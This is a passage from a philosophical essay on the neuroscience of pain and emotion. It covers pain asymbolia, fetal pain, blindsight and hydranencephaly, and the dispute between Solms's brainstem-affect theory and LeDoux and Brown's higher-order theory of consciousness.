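Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that these patients have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Their indifference to threats supports this. They ignore a punch that has not landed, and a change in how pain feels would not explain that, because the punch does not hurt yet. If Klein is right, asymbolia shows how a person normally relates to pain but leaves open whether pain itself has parts. David Bain combines the two views. He thinks that the patients no longer care about their bodies, and that their pains are therefore not unpleasant.

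### Whether asymbolia is pain at all

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain. When Schilder and Stengel pricked one patient's left hand and asked whether it had hurt, she said it did, but she didn't know what it was, and perhaps her heart hurt. In a later study by the same doctors, two patients remembered the doctors inflicting pain but said they had not felt it. Many of the patients had trouble understanding language because of their brain damage, so it is unclear what they meant by "hurt".

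In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) accept that the reports are few and ambiguous but think Griffith and Kind go too far. Brain damage often affects neighbouring areas with unrelated functions, so a language problem in the same patient need not explain the indifference to pain. Some patients had no language problem and still described what they felt as pain. Those who never described it as pain may have been unable to feel pain, and if so, their doctors should not have diagnosed asymbolia. Duval and Klein also expect people to describe pain inconsistently when it feels unlike any they have had before.

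Griffith and Kind also argue that Grahek's view contradicts itself. If pain essentially has a sensory and an affective side, an experience with only one of them cannot be pain. Duval and Klein answer that pains may usually share a cluster of features without every pain having all of them. People normally have kidneys, for example, but someone who has lost both and relies on dialysis is still human. This is a good answer, and in any case what the patients feel matters more here than whether we call it pain. Griffith and Kind agree that the patients feel something. If the feeling burns or stings as pain does but isn't unpleasant, the sensory side can occur without the affective side.

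Other cases make this more plausible. Patients on morphine often report that their pain is still there but no longer moves them, though Duval and Klein admit that these reports come from people who are "very, very high on morphine". *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) describes people with chronic pain whose surgeons cut connections to the front of the brain. They still reacted automatically to painful stimuli, and they said that their pain felt the same and was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Gerrans also quotes someone with depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself, whose pain felt "as if it were somebody else's pain".

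These people may not all have lost the same thing. Some might still find pain unpleasant but feel detached from it or care less about it. So there is fairly good evidence that people can feel intense pain without being much troubled by it, but weaker evidence that pain can lack unpleasantness entirely.

The evidence for the opposite case, unpleasantness without the sensory side of pain, comes largely from one patient. Markus Ploner and colleagues applied a hot laser to the arm of a man whose stroke had damaged the somatosensory areas of his brain. He felt no clear pain, only something unpleasant that he could not describe or locate exactly. According to Duval and Klein, many readers think he simply had a pain he could not locate well.

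No single region produces the unpleasantness either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still found pain emotionally significant despite severe damage to the anterior cingulate and the insula, the region most often linked to asymbolia. The affective side of pain may therefore depend on a network that has no essential part, or one that can reorganise after damage.

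### What people learn about pain

Even if pain has two sides, either could depend on concepts, and the standard definition of pain may seem to imply that pain as a whole does. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that people associate with actual or potential damage to the body, or describe in terms of such damage. The association added in a note that each person learns to use the word through injuries early in life.

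Critics objected that babies and people with dementia can have pain that they cannot describe, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* explains. In 2020 the association removed the reference to description from its definition. Andersen (2021), in *This is not the end*, gives the new wording, which covers experiences that accompany tissue damage and experiences that resemble those. The association also revised its notes, which now include the points that people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences and that speech is only one of several ways to express pain.

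Learning the concept of pain through experience is different from needing the concept to feel pain. A child who learns the word "pain" from a grazed knee presumably felt something when the knee hit the ground. Children also learn the word "red" from red things, and few people would conclude that they saw no red before they learned it. The association's note is compatible with the view that learning changes how pain feels, but gives no evidence for that view.

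The definition also requires pain to be unpleasant, so anyone who applies it strictly must deny that people with asymbolia are in pain. But the association wrote it for doctors and researchers, who need to agree on what they are treating, and it cannot settle what people with asymbolia feel.

### Derbyshire and the pain that "just is"

The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire once held that pain requires a developed mind as well as a working nervous system. According to Dominsky and Solt's *Fetal Pain* (2026), he suggested that nothing deserves to be called pain until about 12 months after birth. Most sceptics about fetal pain made much weaker claims. An influential 2005 review by Susan Lee and colleagues, for instance, placed the earliest possible pain at 29 or 30 weeks of pregnancy, when connections begin to work between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

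Derbyshire's earlier view implies that newborn babies do not feel pain, which is hard to believe. As late as the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns without adequate pain relief. They changed their practice after research showed that newborns had strong stress responses to surgery and recovered better with proper anaesthesia. Stress responses do not prove that a baby feels anything, but newborns also cry and pull away, and few people today would treat this as mere reflex.

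Derbyshire later changed his mind. Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020), in *Reconsidering fetal pain*, disagree about the morality of abortion but agree that scientists can no longer rule out fetal pain before 24 weeks. One of their reasons is that, from about 12 weeks, fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. In ferrets, sounds cause activity in this layer that resembles the later activity of the auditory cortex. Derbyshire and Bockmann think the subplate might similarly support an early form of pain.

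Derbyshire and Bockmann's other reason is based on a distinction between knowing that one is in pain and simply being in pain. An adult in pain is aware that the pain is their own, locates it in the body and judges how serious it is, such as whether it is indigestion or a heart attack. Derbyshire and Bockmann do not think a fetus could have an experience like this, but they propose that it might feel a pain that "just is", without understanding it in any way.

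Derbyshire and Bockmann say much the same about colour. When adults see red, they know they are seeing a colour, and they see it as part of something larger, such as a sunset or a traffic warning. Derbyshire and Bockmann think it is hard for us to have a pure experience of red. This resembles James's view that no adult has a simple sensation by itself, and like James they leave room for simpler experiences at the start of life. They therefore offer some support to both sides, since adult pain may be thoroughly mixed with memory and understanding, while the earliest pain, if it exists, involves neither.

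This leaves open what happens to the simple pain as a child grows up. It might remain as part of adult pain, with thoughts and memories added, or understanding might change it so much that no such part remains. Nobody can remember being a fetus, so we can't find out by comparing the early pain with adult pain from memory.

Dominsky and Solt conclude in their October 2026 review that whether a fetus can feel pain is still an open question. They describe experiments from the 1990s in which doctors put a needle either into a vein inside the fetus's liver, where there are nerves, or into the point where the umbilical cord joins the placenta, where there are none. The fetus's stress hormones rose only when the needle entered the liver, and giving the fetus fentanyl, a strong painkiller, beforehand reduced the response. A fetus therefore detects and reacts to harmful stimuli from around 18 to 20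 weeks, but such reactions can occur without consciousness.

Professional bodies and researchers still disagree about when a fetus might begin to feel pain. In 2022 Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists judged fetal pain unlikely before 28 weeks, while some researchers think it plausible from 20 to 22 weeks. Dominsky and Solt see no evidence that establishes a threshold. They argue that doctors can still have good reasons to give a fetus pain relief during surgery, both to reduce its stress response and in case it suffers. Derbyshire has not gone back to treating fetal pain as impossible. But in a later presentation, *What we can say about fetal pain*, he sees no reason to change how doctors perform abortions or fetal surgery.

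If a fetus feels pain, then pain does not require the concept of pain, and probably requires no concepts at all. But it is less certain that a fetus feels anything than that it lacks concepts. Newborn babies are better evidence, because they almost certainly have no concept of injury and there is much less doubt that they can suffer.

### Unpleasantness as a simple feeling

Every pain could have a sensory side and an affective side without either depending on concepts. A chord is made up of notes, but the notes may have no parts a listener can hear. Someone who believes the puzzle of consciousness lies in simple sensations can accept Grahek's account of asymbolia and say that ordinary pain combines two simple feelings, such as a burning sensation and its unpleasantness.

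What people understand seems to affect how bad their pain is. Hofbauer mentions Henry Beecher's 1946 report of soldiers who felt little pain from grave wounds when the wounds meant they would leave the battlefront. The same soldiers reacted normally to the pain of an injection. But this influence may be only causal, like the influence of learning French that Tye describes. Relief at leaving the front could make the pain less unpleasant even if the thought of leaving is not part of what the remaining pain is like.

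Unpleasantness may even be a better example of a simple sensation than redness. Its feel does not obviously depend on comparing it with other feelings, and a baby who has not learned to tell a burn from a cut may still feel that something is bad. But unpleasantness always seems to belong to something else, such as a burn, an itch or hunger. Ploner's patient comes closest to being an exception, and even he felt the unpleasantness somewhere in his arm or hand.

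Unpleasantness is also more closely connected to behaviour than redness is. We can easily imagine a duplicate of you whose burns feel the way your cuts do, but it is much harder to imagine one who finds burns delightful and yet screams, pulls away and begs for them to stop, as you do. In this respect unpleasantness is like the shape of a cube, which we cannot easily swap for another shape even in imagination. We can still ask why being burnt feels like anything, but it seems less arbitrary that it should feel bad.

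## Whether a theory should begin with raw feeling or with memory and concepts

If unpleasantness is a better example of a simple sensation than redness, it may also be a better place to begin a theory of consciousness. Some scientists go further and think feelings such as pain, hunger and fear were the first experiences to evolve, and that conscious perception and thought developed from them. Others think people feel nothing, not even fear, until their brains combine signals from the senses and the body with memories and concepts. Both groups are dissatisfied with Koch's plan to study visual awareness first and set feelings aside.

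### Seeing without visual sensations

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks a theory of consciousness has to explain sensations, and that sensing is separate from recognising. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) traces this view to his work with a monkey called Helen. Larry Weiskrantz, his doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, had removed Helen's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. She seemed completely blind. But a much older pathway from her eyes to her midbrain was intact, and Humphrey wondered why a monkey couldn't see with it if a frog can.

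He sat and played with Helen and gave her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Still, she seemed unsure of herself, and when something frightened her she stumbled about as if in the dark.

Weiskrantz then tested a man known as DB, who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery and said he could see nothing in one half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess what was there, DB guessed correctly where objects were and what shape they were, to his great surprise. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

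Humphrey concludes that sensation and perception are different kinds of representation. Perception represents what is out in the world, such as an apple being red, while sensation represents what is happening to the person and how they evaluate it, such as a horrible pain in their toe. On this view, DB had lost visual sensation on one side but kept some perception. Rubens and Benson's patient had roughly the opposite problem, since he could see a stethoscope well enough to describe it but did not recognise it. The two cases suggest that sensing and recognising are fairly independent, so scientists might explain one before the other. But DB could do much less with his blind side than a healthy person can, and he may have had some faint experience that he did not want to call seeing.

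A more recent patient, TN, is harder to classify. Two strokes destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides, and he says he has no visual sensations. But he can walk through a room full of obstacles and identify colours and facial expressions. Unlike DB, he comments on what he perceives without anyone asking him to guess. Humphrey believes TN can think and talk about what is in front of him even though his vision has no phenomenal character. A liberal might wonder whether TN's awareness of a smile has a non-sensory feel, which his denial of visual sensations does not rule out.

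Humphrey also has a theory of how sensations evolved, which goes roughly like this:

1. A simple sea creature wriggles in one way when light falls on it and in another way when salt touches it, depending on whether the stimulus is good or bad for it.
2. Its descendants need a record of what is happening to them. They get one by monitoring the commands for their own responses.
3. Later, wriggling stops being useful. The commands now go to a map of the body inside the brain and no longer move any muscles.
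4. This creates a loop between the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Activity going round the loop settles into a complex, lasting pattern, which the animal experiences as a sensation.

Humphrey admits that this is at best partly right. The first three steps plausibly explain how an animal could come to register what is happening to it. The fourth has to explain why registering it feels like anything to the animal. Humphrey's answer is that the brain represents the activity as having a strange quality that it doesn't really have, much as the text of *Moby Dick* describes a white whale without being white or whale-like. But a text describes a whale only to someone who can read it, and Chalmers would presumably ask why experience accompanies the brain's reading of its own activity.

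### Starting with affect

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, began his theory with affect, the scientific term for feelings that are good or bad to have. He believed that all mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems, which he named in capitals: SEEKING, LUST, CARE, PLAY, RAGE, FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF. These systems lie mainly beneath the cortex. Animals treat electrical stimulation of such regions as a reward or a punishment, which Panksepp took as a sign that it feels good or bad.

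Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, distinguish three levels. The primary level consists of the basic emotions themselves. At the secondary level, an animal learns what to fear or seek, and at the tertiary level, a person can think about their emotions. An animal at the primary level could feel sad without recognising that it was sad or knowing why. Solms and Panksepp call this anoetic consciousness, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for experience that involves no knowledge.

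Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, has since turned this into an argument about the hard problem. In Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Chalmers is right that explaining what vision or memory does leaves open why experience accompanies it.
2. This is because vision and memory don't need experience. People can perceive things without being aware of them, and learn things without knowing that they have.
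3. A feeling, by contrast, cannot occur without anyone feeling it. As Solms asks, "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"?
4. So someone who hopes to explain experience by its function should study what feelings do.
5. Affect is therefore the elementary form of consciousness, and conscious perception and thought depend on it.

A body has to keep its temperature, water and so on within certain limits. Reflexes can manage this in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones an animal has to choose what to do, and Solms thinks that feelings guide the choice. Moving further from what the body needs feels bad, and moving closer feels good. An animal that is both thirsty and tired cannot attend to everything at once, so feelings also determine which need comes first. Solms does not think that thermostats are conscious, or even that every living thing is.

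### Whether vision was the wrong choice

Solms's main target is Francis Crick, who worked on consciousness with Koch. Crick planned to compare what happens in the brain when someone sees a thing consciously with what happens when they see it unconsciously. Whatever occurred only in the first case would be the neural correlate of visual consciousness, and he expected to find something similar in other kinds of experience. He chose vision because scientists understood it better than any other sense.

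Solms first objects that an object can't be experienced without someone to experience it, so perhaps researchers should look for the perceiver rather than for particular perceptions. This is close to Kriegel's claim that subjective character makes an experience conscious. Solms adds that a subject exists because of affect. Asymbolia, in which people may feel pain without finding it unpleasant, is not a counterexample, since some people with the condition are cheerful and so still have affect.

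Crick has a good answer to the complaint that vision can occur unconsciously. His method compares a process when it is conscious with the same process when it is not, so it requires a process that can be either. If feelings are always conscious, researchers cannot compare a conscious feeling with the same feeling when it is unconscious. They could compare hunger with the control of blood pressure, which Solms says goes on without feeling, but the two also differ in many other ways.

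So Solms's first four steps show at most that explaining vision might not be enough, not that Crick should have studied something else. Solms's other two objections to Crick are about where in the brain consciousness arises, and they are the main support for his last step.

### Children born without most of the cortex

If consciousness arises in the cortex, people with almost no cortex should not be conscious. Solms therefore relies heavily on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The neuroscientist Björn Merker joined an online group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its emails, and saved about 1,200 with useful observations. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, which included a trip to DisneyWorld, and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five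 years old.

In Merker's description, which Solms quotes at length, the children smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, cried and arched their backs when displeased. A familiar adult's play could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. The children preferred some toys, tunes and voices to others. A few learned to make a noise by kicking at hanging trinkets, or to start a favourite toy with a switch, and seemed pleased with the result.

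The children also had absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding. Parents easily recognised these lapses, and one phrase for them was "she is off talking with the angels". Merker considered this weighty evidence of consciousness, presumably because a child who was never conscious could not lose consciousness and regain it. Alan Shewmon's team had earlier examined four children with the condition and judged them all conscious.

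Animal experiments support the same conclusion. Mammals do not fall into a coma when researchers remove their cortex. They still pursue goals, and they become more emotional. But damage to a small part of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, can cause a coma. The smallest brainstem injuries that cause one are in or near a group of cells called the parabrachial nuclei. Solms reasons that if a function depends on a structure, destroying the structure must destroy the function. Since consciousness survives the loss of the cortex but not this damage to the brainstem, he concludes that it arises in the brainstem.

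Koch replies that the deep brainstem nuclei are "enablers" of consciousness and do not supply its content. Cutting a television's power cable makes the picture vanish, but the cable does not produce the picture. Coma after brainstem damage is therefore weak evidence by itself that the brainstem produces consciousness. Solms thinks the evidence from the children answers this objection, because they have little cortex for the brainstem to switch on and yet seem to have feelings.

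This is a fair answer, but children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortical tissue, which might contribute. The parents may also have read more into a smile than a stranger would, though Merker's visits and Shewmon's examinations reduce this worry.

A more serious difficulty is that these children grew up without the cortex. In *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* (Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007), Panksepp accepts the general view that an adult who lost the whole neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex, would fall into a vegetative state, with periods of wakefulness but no sign of being aware of anything. By Solms's own test, this would count in favour of the cortex. The brainstem of a child who never had much cortex may have taken over work it does not do in other people.

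Panksepp and colleagues reply that vegetative patients might have raw feelings without being able to show or reflect on them. They warn that patients may feel intense thirst when doctors withdraw food and water, since the brain regions that produce thirst are usually undamaged. This is a good reason for doctors to be careful. But if patients can have feelings without showing any sign of them, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

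### A model with two parts

In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) set out a more detailed version of the theory. It gives separate roles to two systems in the upper brainstem. The ascending reticular activating system keeps the rest of the brain awake. The periaqueductal gray, a tube of cells around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, makes being awake pleasant or unpleasant. They think these two systems together are the minimum a brain needs to feel anything.

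The division helps with the comparison to a power cable, because it separates being awake from feeling. When researchers damage only the periaqueductal gray in animals, the animals stay awake but stop expressing emotion, a state one team described as an "affective blank stare". More extensive damage removes almost every behavioural sign of consciousness. The periaqueductal gray must therefore do something besides keeping the brain awake. But it also controls crying out, freezing and fleeing, so an animal with this damage may still have feelings it cannot express.

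Sal-Sarria and colleagues also use the model to estimate when experience begins. The brainstem has its basic structure by the middle of pregnancy, long before the cortex matures. From about 28 weeks, a fetus has organised cycles of sleep and waking, reacts to new events and withdraws from unpleasant ones. Sal-Sarria and colleagues therefore consider the last third of pregnancy the most likely time for the first feelings, which bears on the dispute about fetal pain. Their estimate assumes that the two systems are enough to produce feeling, since the dates mark only when those systems are ready to work.

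### From behaviour to feeling

Everyone in this dispute has to decide what behaviour can show about feelings. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, but in ordinary life a child's laughter is good evidence that the child is enjoying itself. Solms thinks it unreasonable to apply a stricter standard to children without a cortex.

Blindsight gives some reason to be stricter about inferring feeling from behaviour. Helen picked up peanuts as if she saw them, and if Humphrey is right, she had no visual sensations. Similarly, a brainstem might produce laughter and crying without any feeling. But the children's behaviour is much more varied than DB's guesses. They learn, have favourites, and respond to the same person in different ways as a game goes on. This makes it likely that they feel something, but it is weaker evidence that other people's feelings arise in the brainstem.

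Solms also cites adults who report strong emotions when surgeons stimulate certain regions beneath the cortex. He says there can be no better evidence that these regions generate feelings. But these patients also have a working cortex, which they use to describe what happened. The stimulation may start a process that becomes a feeling only when it reaches the cortex. The same problem affects Solms's point that most psychiatric drugs act on chemicals that come from the brainstem. The brainstem sends these chemicals all over the brain, so a drug that lifts someone's mood could do so by acting on the cortex.

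In a paper published in *Neuron* in May 2026, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argue more broadly that many experiments confuse experience with information processing, according to the Institute for Basic Science's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* (2026). For example, a researcher can make a picture invisible by showing another picture straight after it, a method known as masking. But masking also makes the brain process the first picture less thoroughly, so any difference between the seen and unseen pictures may have nothing to do with experience as such.

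The four researchers take no position on whether animals or fetuses are conscious. They think scientists lack reliable methods for finding out, and they recommend studying cases like blindsight, in which people lose the experience but keep much of the processing. Their criticism applies to Crick's method, since masking is a common way of comparing conscious with unconscious vision. It also applies to the signs of feeling Solms relies on, because learning to press a switch is a kind of information processing.

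### Cherries and red marbles

LeDoux's view of where a theory should begin goes back to his work as a student in the 1970s with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers could get the right half, which could not speak, to make a patient stand up. When they asked him why, he answered at once that he needed to stretch, though the left half of his brain, which produced the answer, had no information about the real reason. LeDoux and his supervisor, Michael Gazzaniga, concluded that everyone's brain makes up stories to explain what their body is doing. LeDoux later came to think that emotions arise partly in this way.

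In *How does the non-conscious become conscious?*, LeDoux (2020) praises vision research as rigorous but thinks it leaves out too much. Laboratory studies often use dots and lines, which mean nothing to the people looking at them. In real life people see pencils, bicycles and tuna sandwiches, and nobody is born knowing what these are. LeDoux's main example is a cherry and a red marble. They may have much the same colour, shape and size, but we know from experience that one is a fruit and the other belongs to a game. He writes that memory turns "meaningless sensations into meaningful perceptions". Fechner made nearly the same point in 1866 with an orange and a varnished ball.

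LeDoux supports this with the anatomy of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which he thinks is important for consciousness. Most researchers study how one part of it, the dorsolateral region, receives signals from the visual cortex. But this region receives more signals from areas that deal with memory and concepts, and from other prefrontal areas connected to them, than from the visual cortex. LeDoux infers that what comes just before a conscious experience may be something memory has already altered rather than a bare sensation.

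The number of connections is only a rough guide to what an experience is like, since a few connections could carry the most important signals. LeDoux's complaint about dots and lines shows that they are poor examples of ordinary experience, but they may still be a good place to begin, as fruit flies were in genetics. LeDoux allows that a person without any prefrontal cortex might have some experience, especially of simple stimuli like those used in the laboratory. But he does not think this would be raw sensation, because he expects other areas involved in concepts to do some of what the prefrontal cortex normally does.

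### How fear might be put together

LeDoux became known for his research on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps animals respond to danger. Many people came to call it the brain's fear centre, a description he rejects. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), he and the philosopher Richard Brown describe it instead as part of a defensive survival circuit. This circuit makes a person freeze and makes their heart race, but its activity is not itself fear.

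Their account is a version of higher-order theory, the view that a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state. They illustrate it with someone who finds a snake at their feet:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake. At the same time, the survival circuit makes the person freeze and raises their heart rate.
2. Memory supplies the fact that snakes can be harmful. None of this is conscious yet.
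3. The person's brain registers the freezing and the racing heart. These match what the person has learned about fear since childhood, a body of knowledge that LeDoux and Brown call a fear schema.
4. Memories of who the person is and what has happened to them make the danger a danger to *them*.
5. Areas of the cortex that deal with attention and short-term memory combine all this and then represent the combination again. This second representation is the conscious experience of being afraid.

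If the fourth step were missing, the person might be aware that something dangerous was happening but would not feel fear. LeDoux and Brown summarise this as "no self, no emotion". On their account, the brain makes fear conscious in the same way it makes seeing a pencil conscious, and the two experiences differ because they have different ingredients. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* groups LeDoux with other theorists who think that circuits beneath the cortex are never enough for an emotion.

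LeDoux and Brown cite evidence that activity in the survival circuit and the feeling of fear can each occur without the other. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to see, the amygdala and the body react, but people report no fear, even when asked to examine their feelings carefully. The same happens when someone with blindsight faces a threat on their blind side. Damage to the amygdala weakens the body's reactions to danger but does not stop people from feeling afraid.

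This is good evidence that the amygdala is not a fear centre, but it is much less damaging to Solms, who thinks that feelings arise in the brainstem. The evidence from unseen pictures is also open to the objection in the *Neuron* paper, which LeDoux co-wrote. A picture that people cannot see may affect the brain too weakly to cause fear, whichever theory is right. Blindsight is better evidence in this respect, though a threat on the blind side may also have a weaker effect than one the person sees.

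The theory also has difficulty with the hard problem. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review with the same title as LeDoux's book, asks why a second representation should be anything more than further thinking. If the first representation can occur without experience, it is unclear why adding another would produce any. LeDoux and Brown might reply that having an experience just is being aware of one's own state in this way. Someone who thinks the hard problem is real will find this no more satisfying than Solms's claim that affect is felt by nature.

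### Whether a feeling can go unfelt

Solms's third step is that nobody can have an unconscious feeling. LeDoux and Brown also say that emotions can never be unconscious, and that a person who isn't aware of being afraid isn't afraid. But their conclusion is the opposite of his. Since people can react to danger without conscious fear, they infer that the circuits behind those reactions do not produce fear.

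Both sides can accept that a feeling must be felt, because this is true by definition. A visual experience must be experienced for the same reason. Vision can be unconscious only if "vision" means the ability to use light, which Helen still had. If "affect" likewise means the ability to detect what the body needs and act on it, then affect can be unconscious too. Solms compares what vision does with what a feeling is like, which makes the two seem more different than they are.

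Solms could reply that some tasks require feeling, particularly choosing what to do in new conditions. That claim is more interesting, but he has not shown that it is true. He grants that evolution might have found a way to do this without feeling, and answers that it is also possible to move about without legs, though we use them. But we understand how legs enable an animal to walk, and we do not yet understand why keeping track of hunger or thirst should feel like anything. The comparison therefore assumes what a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain.

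Panksepp's position also requires that an animal can have a feeling without knowing that it does. LeDoux and Brown find this hard to make sense of, and point out that Panksepp once described such states as "perhaps truly unconscious". But having a feeling does seem to be different from knowing about it. A tired child may be miserable without having the thought "I am miserable", and an adult may notice how tense they have been only when the dentist stops drilling. These examples suggest that awareness of a feeling need not involve a concept of it, though they do not show that a feeling could exist without *any* awareness of it.

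### Animals and infants

LeDoux and Brown think that a rat might be aware that it is in danger, but that its state isn't fear unless it is aware of itself as the one in danger. They don't claim to know what rats experience, and they say that behaviour alone cannot show it, because a brain can do a great deal of thinking unconsciously. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux writes that fear, unlike danger, is not universal. Solms and Panksepp answer that requiring creatures to report their experiences excludes every animal except humans, which makes no sense in the light of evolution.

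Humphrey disagrees with both sides. He thinks only mammals and birds have sensations, and connects this with warm blood. Nerves work about 5% faster for each extra degree, so warming a brain from 15°C to 37°C nearly triples their speed. The extra speed would make it easier for activity to keep going round the loops in his theory. Humphrey also thinks mammals and birds behave as if they have sensations. For example, they seek out pleasant sensations for their own sake and seem to understand what others feel. He finds little of this behaviour in lizards, frogs or even octopuses, which he considers highly intelligent.

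Some of these signs require much more than sensation, since an animal could feel pain without having any idea what others feel. Humphrey also argues that if Helen had no visual sensations when she relied on her midbrain, then frogs, which always rely on theirs, have none either. But Helen had lost a cortex that her visual system had developed to use, whereas a frog's midbrain evolved to work without one. Solms's argument has the same difficulty in reverse, because what a brain can do without a part it normally has may differ from what it could do if it had never had that part.

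Theorists also disagree about newborn babies. Humphrey suggests that babies may start life with blindsight, because their visual cortex develops a great deal in the first six months as its fibres gain their insulation. He leaves open whether newborns feel pain. Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that signals about the state of the body travel mostly along slow fibres with little or no insulation, so a baby can have feelings before its cortex is mature. Their reply works only if feelings do not depend on the cortex, but it shows that late insulation is poor evidence that newborns lack feelings.

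Babies are a harder case for LeDoux and Brown than for the other theorists. LeDoux and Brown describe the self as a set of memories about who you are, what has happened to you and how you tend to think and act. According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, children have hardly any lasting memory of past events before the age of three or four, and do not recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about 18 to 24 months old. If fear requires such memories, a one-year-old who screams at a large dog is not afraid. LeDoux and Brown could say that fear requires only a simpler kind of self, but then they would need to say what it consists of. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think it consists of the body and its needs, and depends on the brainstem.

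LeDoux and Brown could also say that the child is in distress but does not yet feel fear as adults know it. This is more plausible, but it would mean that some distress comes before autobiographical memory, so their theory of fear would leave out the simplest way of feeling bad. Their account seems most convincing for emotions that obviously involve thought, such as the fear of death or of failing an exam.

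LeDoux has since changed his mind about the self. In a June interview with Horgan (2026) for *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, he said that while writing *The Four Realms of Existence* he had begun to see the self as an unnecessary idea. He can still say that personal memories help to produce fear, but the claim "no self, no emotion" now needs restating. He also complained, and Solms would agree, that scientists who study consciousness tend to prefer perception to emotion, which LeDoux considers the most important kind of consciousness in human life.

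### Observations that could decide between them

The two theories make different predictions about what should happen when parts of the brain stop working.

| | Solms and Sal-Sarria and colleagues | LeDoux and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| The periaqueductal gray stops working, but the cortex still works | The person feels nothing good or bad | Fear is weaker but still possible |
| The areas of cortex that represent a person's own states stop working, but the brainstem still works | Feelings continue, and may be stronger | The person has no conscious feelings |
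| A baby without autobiographical memories faces a threat | It can feel afraid | It reacts, but does not feel fear as adults do |

The first row would be the clearest test if someone with extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray could still talk. In the rare cases of such damage, people show almost no sign of consciousness, so they cannot say whether they have feelings.

There is some evidence for the second row. Solms cites patients who had lost areas that LeDoux and others consider essential, the prefrontal lobes and the insula, but who still reported feelings and were unusually emotional. This is a problem for LeDoux and Brown. LeDoux has since said that when one area is damaged, others may be able to do its work. That may well be true, but he would need to say in advance which areas can replace which, or no patient could count against the theory.

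A recent experiment on mice shows why the timing of damage matters. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) tested whether mice can have blindsight. They trained mice to run towards striped targets on a screen. The mice were rewarded for running to the central target if it appeared alone, and to the side target if there was also one on the left or right. A mouse could therefore report that it saw nothing at the sides by running to the centre.

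The researchers then removed the primary visual cortex on the left side of the brain, which processes the right side of the visual field. Most of the mice now ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right, as if they could not see it. But when the target on the right was the only one, they often ran to it, and did so more often than they ran to the right when the screen was blank. By the researchers' criteria, 14 of 16 mice were blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 behaved as if they had blindsight.

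Bhatla and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a drug to briefly switch off one of the brain's two hippocampi, which are essential for forming memories. When they destroyed it instead and tested the mice a day or more later, the mice saw normally, apparently because other parts of the brain had taken over. This fits the fact that people with lasting damage to the hippocampus do not report any loss of vision. Evidence from children and animals that have lived for years without a cortex also calls for caution, since their brains have had much longer to adapt.

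The result does not clearly favour LeDoux, although it suggests that conscious vision normally depends on a part of the brain that handles memory. Bhatla and colleagues speculate that the hippocampus holds visual information for a fraction of a second while an experience forms, which is very different from knowing what a cherry is or remembering one's own past. It is also different from the memory of how colours are related that Lau and his colleagues think we need in order to see red. Solms could accept the result too, since he expects conscious vision to need more than the brainstem.

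Bhatla and colleagues call the vision that the mice lost only "putatively conscious". To test whether the surgery had simply made the target on the right less noticeable, they dimmed it for healthy mice. This did not have the same effect, though they admit that other conditions might. LeDoux and Brown would presumably add that no behaviour by a mouse can show that it has experiences.

Researchers could design a similar test for feelings. They could train an animal to press one lever when something hurts and another when nothing does, then briefly switch off either the periaqueductal gray or the areas involved in memory. If the animal stopped reporting pain, they could check whether it still pulled its paw away from heat. If the reports stopped only when the periaqueductal gray was switched off, that would support Solms, at least for anyone who accepts an animal's choices as evidence of what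 it feels.

People who can talk would be better subjects, but their reports are not perfectly reliable either. In his interview with Horgan, LeDoux proposed that one unconscious model in the brain starts our speech and actions, and that a second model produces our experience. He thinks this explains why people's reports do not always match their experience. If he is right, a patient could sincerely deny being afraid and be wrong. His own theory relies on reports from people who say they feel no fear when their bodies react to a threat, and those reports would then be less reliable than he and Brown assumed.

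## Whether there could be conscious thought without sensation

Solms thinks consciousness began with feelings such as hunger and pain, and Humphrey restricts phenomenal character to sensation. If experience always depends on sensing or feeling, a mind that could think but not sense or feel would have no experience. No such mind is known, so philosophers have tried to imagine one.

### Losing the senses one at a time

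Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, asks you to imagine sitting in a chair with your eyes closed, thinking hard about a philosophical problem, while someone gradually removes your senses:

1. Sight and hearing go first. Your eyes are shut anyway, and the silence may help you concentrate.
2. Taste and smell follow. You were not using them.
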